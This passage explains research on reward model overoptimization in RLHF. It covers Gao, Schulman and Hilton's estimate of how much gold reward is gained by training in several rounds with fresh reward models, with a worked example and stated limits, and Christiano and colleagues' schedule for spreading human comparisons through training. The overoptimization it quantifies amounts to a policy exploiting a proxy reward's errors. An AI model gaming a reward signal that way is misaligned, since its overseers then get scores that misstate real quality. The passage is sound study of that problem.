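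Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh comparisons. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final gold reward rises by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

For example, with α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, one round gives a gold reward of 4.2 and four rounds give 7.7. The gain comes from the β term, which the researchers attribute mainly to responses unlike the training data. The α term, which includes the loss from independent errors in the scores, stays the same.

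Fresh labels may still reduce random noise. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round, so it leaves out any benefit from adding new labels to the old ones. It is also a prediction from single-round experiments, and the researchers expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

Christiano and colleagues' schedule also spreads the comparisons throughout training. The rate of label requests is inversely proportional to the number of steps the agent has taken, so roughly the same number of new labels is collected each time the number of steps doubles.
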